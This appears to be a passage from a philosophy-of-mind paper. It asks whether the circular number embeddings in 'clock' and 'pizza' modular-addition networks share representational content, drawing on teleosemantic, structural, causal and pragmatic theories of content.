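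Shea discusses a related case in vision. When we look at a nearby object, our eyes turn inwards, and the brain can use the difference between their directions to estimate how far away the object is. The processing uses a relation between two states, but the result represents the object's distance, not a relation between the eyes. Shea therefore treats the case as a use of correlation. He also argues that a step in a computation doesn't represent that a relation holds. By this standard, a network can turn E_9 and E_7 into a state that correlates with a sum of 4 without any state representing that 9 + 7 = 4.

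The networks are closer to structural representation than the eyes are, because combining points on the circle mirrors the operation the networks compute. The clock multiplies the coordinates of the two embeddings, which looks like acting on the pair in the way Mallory requires. The pizza is a weaker case because it starts with a plain average, though its absolute values then respond to a line that depends on both points.

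Both networks use the arrangement of the circle, but probably neither circle meets Shea's definition of a structural representation. A clearer case would be a network that computed routes round the dial by stepping from point to point, as the rat's place cells do for routes through a box. If the circles don't meet the definition, E_9 gets its content from correlation alone. It correlates with an operand of 9 in both networks, so the two circles would again have the same content.

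### Salay's objection to realism about content

Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, objects to Shea's realism, the claim that internal states really have content. Shea argues that content explains what a step-by-step causal account leaves out, such as why a rat's varied routes all lead to the same food. Salay grants that describing states as having content is useful, but people who think content is only a useful description can agree, and they also accept that the neurons are real. She argues that the neurons' physical interactions are the only causes in Shea's examples, so he has presupposed that the neurons have content rather than shown it.

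She also suspects that Shea uses "content" in two senses. A thought that lost its content would no longer be that thought, but a group of neurons could lose its supposed content and still play a part in the brain.

The best reply draws on Shea's own case for realism. Shea accepts that content adds nothing to the chain of physical causes. He thinks it consists of relations between a state and its surroundings, such as what the state correlates with and what the system has learned or evolved to do. These relations exist whether or not anyone describes them, so content is real too. A state can lose its content without changing physically, just as a piece of metal stops being the key to a house when the owner changes the lock.

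Shea adds that realism about vehicles predicts that a fault in one vehicle should affect only the processing that relies on it. In a network with n = 59, a fault in the embedding of 9 could spoil the answers for the 117 pairs that contain a 9, but it should not affect the other 3,364.

This reply shows that the vehicles and their relations to the task are real, and that losing content need not change how a neuron works. It is less successful against the objection that Shea presupposes content. Someone who thinks content is only a description can accept the correlations, the training history and the pattern of errors, and still deny that they amount to representing the number 9. Shea can answer that nothing more is needed, because these relations already explain what talk of content is supposed to explain.

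## The view that content is settled before anything reads the state

Millikan and Shea both have to look at what the later layers do before they can say what a circle of embeddings represents. Other philosophers think the circle already has its content when the later layers receive it. Some hold that a state gets its content from its own structure, and others that the content comes from whatever the system produces the state in response to. If either group is right, replacing a pizza network's later layers with a clock network's would not change what the circle represents.

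### Error and the target of a representation

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, defends the structural version by starting from error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone sees a crumpled newspaper blowing along the street and takes it for a cat. The person's brain state is aimed at the newspaper, which Cummins calls its target, but its content is a cat. The error is the mismatch between target and content.

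Cummins's main example is a chess program. While looking ahead, it needs to represent the position that a series of moves would lead to. It fills in a table of squares and pieces, but the table shows a different position, a stalemate, so the program rejects a move for a bad reason. The target is the position the moves would lead to, and the content is the position in the table. If the target determined the content, the table would represent the right position however the program had filled it in. If the content determined the target, the stalemate would have been the target all along. Neither case would involve an error, so Cummins concludes that content and target must depend on different facts.

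In Cummins's view, the use of a representation determines its target, not its content. A chess program may have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, and the rest of the program treats whatever is stored there as the current position, even when the stored table shows a different one. Cummins thinks that people who try to explain a state's content by its use are explaining its target instead. A representation is also neither correct nor mistaken until something applies it to a target. Similarly, a student can write a true sentence in an exam and still get the answer wrong because the sentence doesn't answer the question.

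Cummins holds that structure determines content, so a representation represents whatever is isomorphic to it, meaning whatever has an exact one-to-one structural correspondence with it. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, notes that on this view it represents all such things equally. A circle of embeddings would then represent modular addition, the months and the octave at once, and the network's task would determine only which of these the circle applies to. The clock's circle and the pizza's would have the same contents because they have the same geometry.

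Cummins's argument from error is good, but it shows only that content can't depend on how a system uses a state on one particular occasion, which is less than he wants. Millikan's theory already meets this condition, because it ties content to the use for which selection or learning shaped the consumer. A faulty E_10 therefore still misrepresents an operand of 9, even though use determines its content.

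Millikan also finds it odd that Cummins lets a representation be correct when the system can't read it, for example because it is upside down. Cummins could answer that a map doesn't become inaccurate when someone holds it the wrong way up. *The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* (2008) takes up Cummins's own objection to theories on which use determines content. He argues that such theories make it vacuous to explain a system's behavior by what its states represent. This resembles the "dormitive virtue" objection that Shea developed, and Artiga's answer, that past uses fix the content while we explain a present success, applies here too.

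### Structure in neural networks

Paul Churchland's state-space semantics treats a pattern of activity in a neural network as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. The pattern's content depends on where this point lies relative to the others. Simms (2004) observes in *Form and Content in Mental Representation* that philosophers don't usually consider this a resemblance theory, although they could. A practical advantage is that we can compare two networks by the distances among their points, without matching up their units. By this test, two circles of embeddings have the same content even if they lie in different planes.

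O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, also base content on relations among vehicles that mirror relations among the things represented. Simms calls their view "Weight State Semantics", after the connection weights of a network. Looking at the weights helps with the circle because the embedding table, which consists of weights, always contains every point. When a network adds 9 and 7, its activity contains only two of those points, which do not form a circle.

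### Content that a network does not use

If content depends on structure alone, a state can represent something that its own system can't use. In *Representation and unexploited content* (2006), Cummins and his co-authors call this unexploited content. They argue that cognitive science needs a theory that allows for it, and that theories like Millikan's don't.

The midpoint in the pizza algorithm is a possible example. Its direction gives the sum, but its length, L, gives the distance between the two numbers, because

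2L² − 1 = cos w(a − b).

For 1 and 3, L is about 0.87, so L² is 0.75 and the left side is 0.5. This is the cosine of 60 degrees, which is two hours on the dial.

Someone could therefore attach a new output layer to a finished pizza network and train that layer to compute the distance between the two numbers, without changing the embeddings or attention. A defender of unexploited content would say the layer could learn this because the midpoints represented the distance before the layer existed.

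After its rotation, an ideal clock has no such content, because 1 + 3 and 0 + 4 give exactly the same point. On the structural version of the view, the two networks' embeddings have the same content, but their intermediate states have different contents.

The midpoint's length affects the pizza network's answers, since a circle with a short midpoint adds less to the combined scores. But the network doesn't use the length to work out a − b, so the distance is still a fair example of content that the network doesn't exploit.

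A follower of Millikan can describe the same case without unexploited content. From the start, the length carried information about the distance, but it began to represent the distance when the new layer acquired the job of reporting it. This description explains equally well why the new layer could learn.

It also avoids attributing too much content to the midpoint. When n is prime, a midpoint determines both numbers but not their order, so it determines their product and anything else we could calculate from the unordered pair. Cummins could count as content only the facts that a simple geometric feature mirrors, as length mirrors distance. This would exclude the product, since no comparably simple feature of the midpoint mirrors it, but he would then need to say how simple a feature has to be.

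Part of this dispute is about words. By Cummins's own account, the length of a midpoint can't be wrong about the distance until something applies it to that target. Millikan suggests reading "isomorph" wherever Cummins writes "representation", since what she means by a representation is closer to what he calls an application. She can then agree that the midpoint has structure that a later layer could come to use. She and Cummins still disagree about whether this structure has a definite content without any use, and the circle creates a problem for Cummins on this point.

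### Counting the ways to label the circle

Millikan objects that we can often match two structures in several ways. Even if we know that a circle is supposed to represent addition with n = 59, we may not know which point represents which number. If we keep 59 equally spaced points where they are, we can assign the numbers to them in roughly 10⁸⁰ ways, using each number once.

Suppose first that the new labels must keep every pair of numbers the same number of steps apart. The label 0 can go on any of the 59 points. The label 1 must then go on one of the two points next to it, which determines where the rest go. So there are 59 × 2 = 118 such relabellings, of which 59 rotate the labels around the circle and 59 reflect them.

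Suppose instead that the new labels must preserve addition, so that if a + b = c, the replacements for a and b add up to the replacement for c. Then 0 has to stay 0, because no other number is unchanged when added to itself. 1 can become any of the 58 nonzero numbers, and that choice determines the rest, because 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 1 + 1 + 1, and so on. This gives 58 relabellings, each multiplying every number by a fixed amount.

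Only two relabellings preserve both distances and addition. Since 0 stays where it is, 1 can only stay too or move to the other side of 0. One relabelling leaves every label unchanged (a becomes a), and the other reflects the circle (a becomes −a).

The clock face illustrates the difference between these requirements. The table shows what happens to the sum 1 + 3 = 4 under four relabellings.

| Relabelling | New labels for 1, 3 and 4 | Preserves distances | Preserves addition |
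|---|---|---|---|
| a to a | 1, 3, 4 | yes | yes |
| a to −a | 11, 9, 8 | yes | yes |
| a to a + 3 | 4, 6, 7 | yes | no |
| a to 5a | 5, 3, 8 | no | yes |

The requirement about distances also assumes that we know which numbers count as close, which depends on the frequency. Distance on a circle therefore matches a relation among the numbers only after we have chosen a frequency. If we require only that addition be preserved, there are 58 possible labellings rather than two.

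This creates a difficulty for the argument from error. Suppose the embedding layer produces E_10 when the first operand is 9. Cummins needs that point to represent 10 and not 9, or there is no mismatch with the target. But if we turn the labels by one step, the circle has the same shape and that point is labelled 9. If a point represents everything it could stand for under some matching, it represents every number, and no embedding is ever an error. Millikan raises the same difficulty about the chess program, whose table could represent any position on a suitable reading.

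Churchland's version of the view has the same problem. On an evenly spaced circle, E_9 and E_10 have the same pattern of distances to the other points, so relative position can't distinguish them. Adding more circles doesn't help, because we can rotate the labels on all of them together without changing any distance.

The circle is an unusually hard case, however. A map of India fits the country in only one way because the coastline is irregular, so once we know that it is a map of India, its shape shows which dot is Delhi. O'Brien and Opie can use this point, since on their kind of view, a state's effects on behavior tie the system's states to a subject, such as India or the numbers, and resemblance then determines what each state represents within that subject. This works well for irregular subjects, but with a regular circle, knowing that the subject is addition still leaves open which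 point is 9.

A structural theorist could also say that only the whole circle has content and that its individual points have none. This would avoid the problem of labels, but the theory would no longer explain why producing E_10 instead of E_9 is a mistake.

### What makes one point zero

The formula for E_a puts 0 at (1, 0), the top of the dial, only because we chose axes that put it there, and the circle itself has no top. We can see from the geometry that two points are two steps apart, but not what they add up to.

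The sum of the points at 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock depends on which point of the dial is zero. If the top is zero, they are 1 and 3, and their sum is at 4 o'clock. If 3 o'clock is zero, they are −2 and 0, and their sum is −2, which is at 1 o'clock. Both choices give a complete and consistent system of addition with n = 12. The circle therefore fixes differences up to sign, but it fixes sums only once something outside the geometry determines which point is zero.

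The embedding table might settle what each point represents. The network looks up one row in response to the token 0, so the point in that row represents zero. The other points get their contents the same way, because each token has its own row.

We can also use the output layer to work out which number a point stands for, if we already know which number each of its answers stands for. With n = 59, we could enter the same point twice and see which answer scores highest. If it is 8, the point must stand for 4, because no other number gives 8 when doubled. (On a clock face, 10 would also give 8, so the test would leave two possibilities.) The test works for both algorithms, provided that the network adds correctly.

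In a working network, the lookup and the output layer have to match. If we turned every embedding by 30 degrees, the clock's sum would move by 60 degrees, because it adds two angles that each moved by 30. The pizza's midpoint would move by 30 degrees, and doubling its angle would also move the sum by 60. In either network, we would then have to turn the output layer's circle by 60 degrees to keep the answers right.

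Either the lookup or the output layer is therefore enough to label the points, but they have different consequences for the structural view. If the output layer labels them, an embedding's content depends on how it is used. If the lookup does, the embeddings can keep their content whatever the later layers do, but that content comes from their source as well as their shape.

### Content from a state's source

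In 1977, Dennis Stampe gave an example of why a source might matter more than resemblance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* retells it, a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in causing it, and it would still be one if it looked little like her. The points on the circle are like the twins in that the geometry doesn't distinguish them, but the network produces only one of them in response to the token 9.

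Fred Dretske based his theory of content on information. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire, but it can't misrepresent the fire, so information alone doesn't allow for error. Dretske therefore added functions. On his 1986 definition, which Cummins quotes, a state means that something is the case if the state's function is to indicate the condition of some object and it does so by indicating that this is the case. For example, a fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is in the tank, and its needle indicates a half-full tank by pointing to the middle. If the needle sticks there when the tank is empty, it misrepresents the tank as half full.

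Cummins thinks that this definition describes a target more than a content, because it concerns what the gauge is supposed to indicate. But Dretske's definition also includes the way the gauge indicates each level, which gives the needle's middle position its own content. A needle stuck in the middle has the actual level as its target and "half full" as its content, so the definition allows the mismatch that Cummins wants.

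In Karen Neander's version, a perceptual state represents whatever the system has the function of producing it in response to. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, calls this "Teleo-Informational Production Semantics", in contrast to Millikan's "Consumer Semantics". The two views differ over what a toad's visual state represents when the toad snaps at a passing insect. For Millikan, it represents food, because snapping helps the toad only if it catches food. For Neander, it represents something small, dark and moving, because this is what the toad's visual system responds to.

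The source version gives the two circles the same content, because in both the clock and the pizza the embedding layer produces E_9 in response to the token 9 and to no other token. On this version, neither the shape of the circle nor anything the later layers do matters, so 59 scattered embeddings would have the same contents if the embedding layer had the function of producing them in response to the same tokens.

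However, the later layers matter to how the embedding layer got its function, because training adjusts E_9 through an error signal that passes back through them. Similarly, in Dretske's later work, a state acquires the function of indicating something when the system recruits it to control behavior because it indicates that thing. So a source theory of this kind makes content independent of how the later layers use a state today, but not of how they used such states during training.

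For example, the sixth frequency that Nanda and colleagues found varies with the token as reliably as the other five. On the structural version, it represents the numbers as well as the others do. On a source version that requires functions, it probably carries information without representing anything, because the later layers hardly used it and so training did little to preserve it.

A defender of Neander can accept that functions depend on later effects. Success at addition may explain why the embedding layer has a function, even if that function is only to produce E_9 in response to a 9.

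### Which cause a state represents

A state has a chain of causes, so a source theory has to say which one the state represents. When someone sees a dog, the dog causes a pattern on the retina, and the pattern causes a state in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that limiting the theory to normal conditions doesn't single out the dog, because the pattern on the retina also causes the state under normal conditions.

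The network has a similar chain. A researcher chooses the sum 9 + 7, software turns the 9 into a token, and the token selects a row of the embedding table, E_9. E_9 could represent the number, the token or the selection of the row.

Dretske replies that a distant object can cause the same state by many routes. A dog causes one pattern on the retina from the front and another from the side. No single pattern is present every time the brain state occurs, so the state carries information about the dog rather than any one pattern. This reply would help with a network that produced the same embedding for "9", "nine" and "IX". The networks trained on modular addition have only one token for each number, so E_9 carries information about the token as reliably as about the number.

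Neander relies instead on the difference between means and ends. The visual system responds to patterns on the retina as a means of responding to dogs, but not the other way around. We could likewise say that the embedding layer responds to the token as a means of responding to the operand. The difficulty is showing that the network's job is to add numbers and not just to match tokens with other tokens.

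Suppose the researchers had let the token 1 stand for 2, the token 2 for 4, and so on, doubling every number modulo 59 and coding the answers in the same way. Doubling preserves addition, so the table of correct answers would contain the same tokens, and the same training would have produced the same network. Nothing in that network, including its later layers, connects the token 9 with the number 9 rather than 18, so the connection comes only from the researchers' convention.

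Theories based on use face the same problem if they say that E_9 represents the number 9. A source theorist can easily include the convention by tracing the token back to the researcher who assigned it. But content that depends on a researcher's convention is like the content of a printed map, which depends on people's understanding. If we want content that doesn't depend on anyone's understanding, it is safer to say that E_9 represents the presence of a particular token. Numbers are also abstract, which makes it hard to treat the number 9 as a cause at all. The encyclopedia lists logical and mathematical relations among the general problems for causal theories.

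This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison of the circles. If E_9 represents a token in the clock, it represents the same token in the pizza. The same holds if the convention lets it represent a number.

On the source version, the contents do differ after the networks combine their inputs. In an ideal clock, the rotation produces the same point for every pair that adds up to 4, so this point represents the sum. In a pizza with n = 59, attention produces a different midpoint for each unordered pair. The midpoint of 1 and 3 therefore represents that pair on the source version, whereas on Millikan's theory it represents the sum.

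## The view that content is an interpretation of the computation

Millikan, Shea, Cummins and Neander look for a relation that gives E_9 its content, such as a history of successful use or a match in structure. Egan doubts that any such relation determines a single content. She thinks what a state represents depends partly on what theorists want to explain. Two theorists could therefore assign different contents to the same circle of embeddings without either being wrong, provided both correctly describe how the network works.

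### Mathematical content and the gloss

Egan illustrates her account with a device that adds. A realization function groups the device's physical states into vehicles, such as numerals, and an interpretation function assigns a number to each vehicle. The device adds if the states that stand for n and m always cause it to enter the state that stands for n + m.

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan calls numbers and other values assigned in this way mathematical content. She finds the same kind of content in Marr's theory of early vision, where a filter takes the brightness at each point of the retinal image and computes how sharply the brightness changes. The theory identifies the filter by the mathematical function it computes, and a filter in a system for hearing could compute the same function.

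To explain how the filter helps an animal see, theorists add that its states represent light or the edges of objects. Egan calls this cognitive content. She treats it as part of an intentional gloss, an informal description that connects the theory to the ability it is meant to explain.

The gloss can change while the mechanism stays the same. Egan imagines a visual mechanism that tracks edges on Earth and an exact copy that tracks shadows on a planet where light behaves differently. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a word that covers edges and shadows. That term would be as correct as "edge", but readers on Earth would find it harder to see how the mechanism helps them.

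A gloss still has to fit the facts. We can justifiably say that a system's states represent share prices only if the states track the market and the system uses them in a way that contributes to the ability in question. But these facts already belong to the theory, and Egan thinks they explain the system's success without the gloss.

### What the account implies for the two networks

Egan's account is easy to apply to the clock and pizza algorithms, though she does not discuss them. In an ideal clock, attention composes two rotations, so its output represents the composed rotation. In an ideal pizza, the output represents the mean of two vectors. These mathematical contents differ, but the gloss is the same for both networks, which add numbers modulo n.

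The number that a token stands for can be called a gloss, even though modular addition is itself a mathematical function. We could take each token to stand for twice its current number without changing anything in the network, including the positions of its embeddings. The position of E_9 is therefore part of the description of the mechanism, while the number is more like the edges in Egan's example.

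Whether the embeddings also differ in mathematical content depends on how we describe the clock. If we say it composes rotations, E_9 represents a rotation in the clock and a vector in the pizza. But we can also treat points in the plane as complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers adds their angles and multiplies their distances from the centre. On this description, the clock multiplies two complex numbers, the pizza averages them, and E_9 represents the same complex number in both.

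The description in terms of complex numbers also covers the faulty E_1 of double length, which doubles the length of the clock's result. The description in terms of rotations leaves that effect out because a rotation has no length. Complex numbers therefore seem the better choice, and if we use them, the contents differ only after the networks combine their inputs.

On Egan's account, the original question has two parts. The networks share a gloss about operands and sums, but they compute different functions to reach the answer. She would reject the further question of which content is the real one. In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan says there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors". We assign the vectors because they help us describe how the mechanism works.

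Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, objects that mathematical content can also depend on facts outside the mechanism. He describes an electronic gate whose output voltage is high when either input is high. The gate computes OR if high voltage means "true", but it computes AND if low voltage means "true", because the output is low only when both inputs are low. How engineers connect the gate to sensors and a mechanical arm determines whether OR or AND explains the arm's movements.

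Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent, such as pressure on one side of the arm, determines which function the gate computes. If so, mathematical content depends on the kind of content that Egan puts in the gloss. The doubled tokens raise the same difficulty for the numbers that embeddings represent. But changing what the tokens stand for affects both networks alike, so it gives no reason to think their embeddings represent different operands.

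### Testing a causal model against a network

Egan's account needs a way to establish which steps a network really carries out. Causal abstraction is a method for doing this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm.

A causal model consists of variables and rules for computing some of them from others. To intervene on a variable is to fix its value and let the rest of the model run. Let L be the network, H a simpler model, and i an intervention on L. Let ω(i) be the matching intervention on H, and let τ translate states of the network into values of the model's variables. The model fits the network if

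τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

for every intervention that has a match. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the model.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that presents two shapes and two faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple model of the task has one variable for whether the shapes match, another for whether the faces match, and a third that compares the first two. A trained network fit this model only after researchers rotated the coordinates of one of its layers.

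On their account, the causal role of the variable for the faces makes it represent that the two faces have the same expression. The variable carries information about whether they do, the system uses that information, and the variable can be wrong. If we set it to "different" when both faces are smiling, the final answer will be wrong. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the part of the network that matches the variable inherits this content. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, so causal role only has to determine the contents of the states in between.

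### Causal models of the clock and the pizza

The table shows what a model of each algorithm would contain, with the values for 9 + 7 on a clock face.

| Variable | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | 9 and 7 | 9 and 7 |
| Points on the circle | 270° and 210° | 270° and 210° |
| Combined vector | 120°, on the edge | 240°, 0.87 of the way to the edge |
| Vector after doubling the angle | no such step | 120°, 0.87 of the way to the edge |
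| Answer | 4 | 4 |

The models have the same operands, points and answer, but different combined vectors. We can reveal the difference by reversing the combined vector while each network is adding 1 and 3. In the clock, the vector moves from 120 to 300 degrees, and the answer changes from 4 to 10. In the pizza, it moves from 60 to 240 degrees, which is on the same line through the centre, so the answer is still 4.

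Yet a pizza network with n = 59 also fits the clock's model if we are free to choose how to match them. We can match each midpoint to the clock's combined vector at twice the midpoint's angle, ignoring the midpoint's length. The combined vector has only 59 possible values, one for each sum. If we set the midpoint anywhere on the line for one of those sums, except at the centre, the pizza network outputs that sum. Under this matching, the midpoint has the same causal role as the combined vector, and both represent the sum.

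The reverse does not hold, because an ideal clock produces the same combined vector for 1 + 3 and 0 + 4, and one vector can't match the different midpoints of those two pairs.

We could rule out the match between the pizza and the clock's model by allowing only linear translations, such as rotating or stretching the axes, because these can't double every angle. We could also require the models to predict every logit, not just the answer. If we replace the midpoint of 1 and 3 with that of 0 and 4, the pizza's answer is still 4, but its logit falls from 0.87 to 0.5, while the same replacement changes nothing in the clock.

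Whether the combined vectors have the same content therefore depends on how much detail the model includes. Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation partly by how well it predicts new cases. The detailed model predicts that a small fault in a pizza network is more likely to cause an error on 0 + 4 than on 1 + 3. The coarser model is enough if we only want to know why the network can add pairs that were not in its training data.

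### How abstract a vehicle can be

In the coarser model, the vehicle that represents a sum of 4 in the pizza algorithm is a whole line of midpoints. Geiger and colleagues accept vehicles of this kind and credit Shea with suggesting that vehicles could be sets of points in the space of a network's possible states.

They also consider a circuit for the task with shapes and faces that checks whether the shapes match but never checks the faces separately. It computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. We can still make it behave as if the shapes were different, but only by fixing one variable and changing which inputs another depends on. The vehicle is then better described as an operation on the circuit than as a set of its states.

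If we allow vehicles as abstract as we like, almost any network can implement almost any algorithm. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 proof of this by Sutter and colleagues. The proof applies to networks that solve the task, are large enough and lose almost no information between layers, and it places no limit on how complicated the translation between network and algorithm may be. A network that met these conditions could count as using both the clock and pizza algorithms.

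Geiger and colleagues accept this result for implementation but deny that every implementation explains what a network does. A contrived translation may work for the inputs researchers used to construct it but fail for others. They therefore prefer translations that identify vehicles the network uses, though they do not require the translations to be linear.

A similar choice arises with errors. Suppose a trained network adds every pair correctly except one. A model that includes the exception fits the network exactly, but under that model the network never makes a mistake. To say that the network misrepresents something, we have to prefer the simpler model of correct addition, although it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues think simplicity or a tendency to correct errors could justify this preference. Egan would agree that theorists need a standard like this, since she allows misrepresentation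 only relative to a task.

### Content as what a readout recovers

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define content in a way that leaves the choice of reader open. A readout is any procedure that extracts a signal from a state. If h is the state, s the signal and π the readout, then

h represents s exactly when π(h) = s.

The readout can be a person's report, a trained decoder, or a search for the input that would produce the state. If someone sees a rope but reports a snake, the state in the visual cortex misrepresents the rope as a snake.

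On this definition, many states can represent the same thing. In one experiment, Onoo and colleagues added noise to the internal states of an image-recognition network until their correlation with the original states was 0.3. They could still recover the input image closely from the network's lower and middle layers, with a correlation of at least 0.9.

If the readout is a network's own later layers, the definition gives the combined vectors different contents in the clock and the pizza. On the clock face, a combined vector at 60 degrees represents 4 in the pizza, where the later layers double the angle, and 2 in the clock, where they don't. The embeddings still have the same content in both networks. With n = 59, if we set the second operand to 0 and treat the rest of the network as a readout of the first, both networks recover the number a from E_a.

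If the reader is instead an experimenter's decoder, content no longer depends on what the network does next. A decoder trained to double angles would recover a sum of 4 from a vector at 60 degrees in either network, even though the clock's later layers would output 2. Another decoder could recover something that neither network uses.

Onoo and colleagues' definition can also count an experimenter's decoding errors as misrepresentations by the network. For misrepresentation to be possible, it requires only that the readout correctly distinguish at least two signals. With n = 59, a decoder that recognised 0 and 1 but misread the other 57 embeddings would meet this requirement, and those 57 would count as misrepresentations even in a network that adds perfectly. A stricter test of the decoder would exclude this case, but the definition doesn't include one. Egan's account avoids the problem because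 it requires a gloss to reflect how the system uses its states.

### Whether interpretation makes content too cheap

Realists object that content can't explain behavior if theorists supply it. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes Egan's gloss as a way for researchers to market their work, governed only by pragmatic principles. Shea's realism also requires content to explain why behavior succeeds or fails, including patterns that a list of immediate causes would miss.

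Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, replies that the vehicles and their correlations with the world already capture these patterns. When a network produces E_10 instead of E_9 and gives 5 as the answer to 9 + 7, the position of E_10 and the later layers explain that answer. Saying that the network misrepresented a 9 classifies the result as an error in addition, which is useful but doesn't identify a further cause.

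Shea answers that someone who accepts all these facts disagrees with him only about the word "representation". Egan denies this because she thinks the facts do not determine a single content. A frog's brain state correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects. Shea chooses the last, since it explains how the frog gets food without relying on the extra fact that small dark things are usually nutritious. Egan objects that the other correlations are just as real, and that the preference for the simpler explanation is the theorist's.

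Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, challenge her with a different argument. Neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with what they already take to be its content. Mace and Roskies argue that if neuroscientists use content to find vehicles, content can't be a mere gloss while the vehicles are real. Similarly, researchers who look for a point on a circle at the angle 2πka/n have already assigned the number a to a token.

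Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that what a state correlates with is an objective fact that helps to determine content but is not itself content. A provisional interpretation can also lead researchers to a vehicle without becoming part of the finished theory. This reply works well for the networks, because when Nanda and colleagues removed the five main frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and it would have fallen whatever anyone took the tokens to represent.

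Her reply to Shea about causes is convincing, but the theorist has less freedom to assign contents in these networks than the frog example suggests. Once we know the task and what the tokens stand for, we can't say that E_10 represents an operand of 9, because the later layers treat it as a 10. We can still choose between descriptions that are true in exactly the same cases, such as "the first operand is 9" and "the answer is nine places after the second operand".

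## Whether a different use amounts to a different content

If the same point on the circle had different contents in a clock network and a pizza network, we would expect a fault in that point to cause different mistakes in each. We can check this on the ideal algorithms by changing one embedding and working out the answers each one gives.

### Turning and stretching an embedding

On the clock face, the right answer to 1 + 3 lies at 120 degrees. If we turn E_1 from 30 degrees to 40, the clock adds 40 and 90 to get 130. In the pizza, the midpoint moves half as far, from 60 degrees to 65, but doubling the angle also gives 130. The results stay equal however far we turn E_1, unless E_1 and E_3 become exactly opposite, in which case the pizza has no result. Both networks switch their answer from 4 to 5 when the turn passes 15 degrees, and at 30 degrees E_1 coincides with E_2.

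Length is different. As the earlier example of 1 + 3 showed, doubling the length of E_1 leaves the clock's answer at 4 but changes the pizza's to 3, because the midpoint shifts towards the longer vector. If one embedding is r times as long as the other and the angle between them is θ, the midpoint shifts by an angle s, where

tan s = (r − 1)/(r + 1) · tan(θ/2).

The midpoint does not shift when the lengths match or the two numbers are the same. Otherwise, it shifts more the farther apart the numbers are. For 1 + 3, the pizza algorithm still outputs 4 until E_1 is about 1.6 times as long as E_3. For 0 + 4, doubling the length of E_0 shifts the midpoint by 30 degrees and changes the output to 2.

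In a clock with several circles, a longer embedding gives its circle more weight in the combined scores, but the answer is still correct as long as every circle points to the right sum.

### Whether length carries content

Since length affects the pizza algorithm's answers, perhaps it is part of what E_1 represents there. If so, a doubled E_1 should represent something that an ordinary E_1 doesn't. The table shows the algorithm's answers when we add various numbers to a doubled E_1, and the first operand that would make each answer right.

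| Number added to the doubled E_1 | Right answer | Pizza's answer | Operand that would make it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 11 |

If we turn E_1 by 30 degrees, it works as a 2 with almost any number we add to it. If we instead double E_1's length, it works as a different operand in every row, so no single operand would make all the answers right. By Millikan's test of matching changes, equal length looks like a background condition of success, as working wings are for the bees.

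A vector's length could carry content in a different system that averages vectors. Suppose a ship's computer averages the headings from two compasses and gives the more reliable compass a longer vector. The average should lean towards that compass, so the length represents how much to trust it. In the pizza algorithm, the average should never lean towards either number, because any lean makes the answer less accurate.

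### One vector with two readings

The case for different contents is stronger after the networks have combined their inputs. When a pizza adds 2 + 2, the midpoint has the same coordinates as E_2, which lies at 60 degrees. This vector stands for an operand of 2 as an embedding, but for a sum of 4 as a midpoint. The midpoint for 8 + 8 has the coordinates of E_8, at 240 degrees, and also stands for a sum of 4, because the pizza's later layers treat opposite vectors alike. The two vectors therefore differ in content as embeddings but not as midpoints.

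We could call E_2 and the midpoint of 2 and 2 one vehicle with two contents, or two vehicles with the same coordinates at different places in the network. Written numbers are a precedent for distinguishing vehicles by place, since the 5 in 52 stands for fifty and the 5 in 25 stands for five. The second description also suits trained networks better. In Yip and colleagues' description of the pizza algorithm, attention uses its own weights to make new vectors from the embeddings, and the network averages those vectors, so the midpoint need not lie in the same plane as the original embeddings.

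This example can't show that a different use makes the content different, because the two vectors also have different origins. The network looks up E_2 in a table but produces the midpoint by averaging. The same problem arises if we compare the pizza's midpoint at 60 degrees with a clock's combined vector at 60 degrees, which stands for a sum of 2. The clock produces its vector by multiplying. Someone who thinks a state's content comes from its source can explain both differences in content without mentioning the later layers.

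A fairer comparison changes only the later layers. Two networks could have identical embeddings and average them in the same way. One adds the hours with the ordinary pizza algorithm. The other finds the time halfway between two hours, going the shorter way round the dial, so it answers 2 for 1 and 3, and 8 for 9 and 7. Its later layers read the midpoint's angle without doubling it. The midpoint of 1 and 3 is the same vector, produced in the same way, in both networks, but it stands for a sum of 4 in the first and a halfway time of 2 in the second.

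These contents have different correctness conditions. Suppose a fault reverses the midpoint, from 60 degrees to 240. The pizza network still answers 4, so the midpoint still represents the sum correctly. The other network answers 8 instead of 2, so the reversed midpoint is an error in that network.

A pizza network that reversed all its midpoints would still get every sum right. Someone who thinks that content comes before use could reply that a reversed midpoint misplaces the average in both networks, but that the mistake doesn't affect the pizza network's answers. That network would then misrepresent something every time it added, which is hard to accept if misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure.

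### Whether a method can be part of the content

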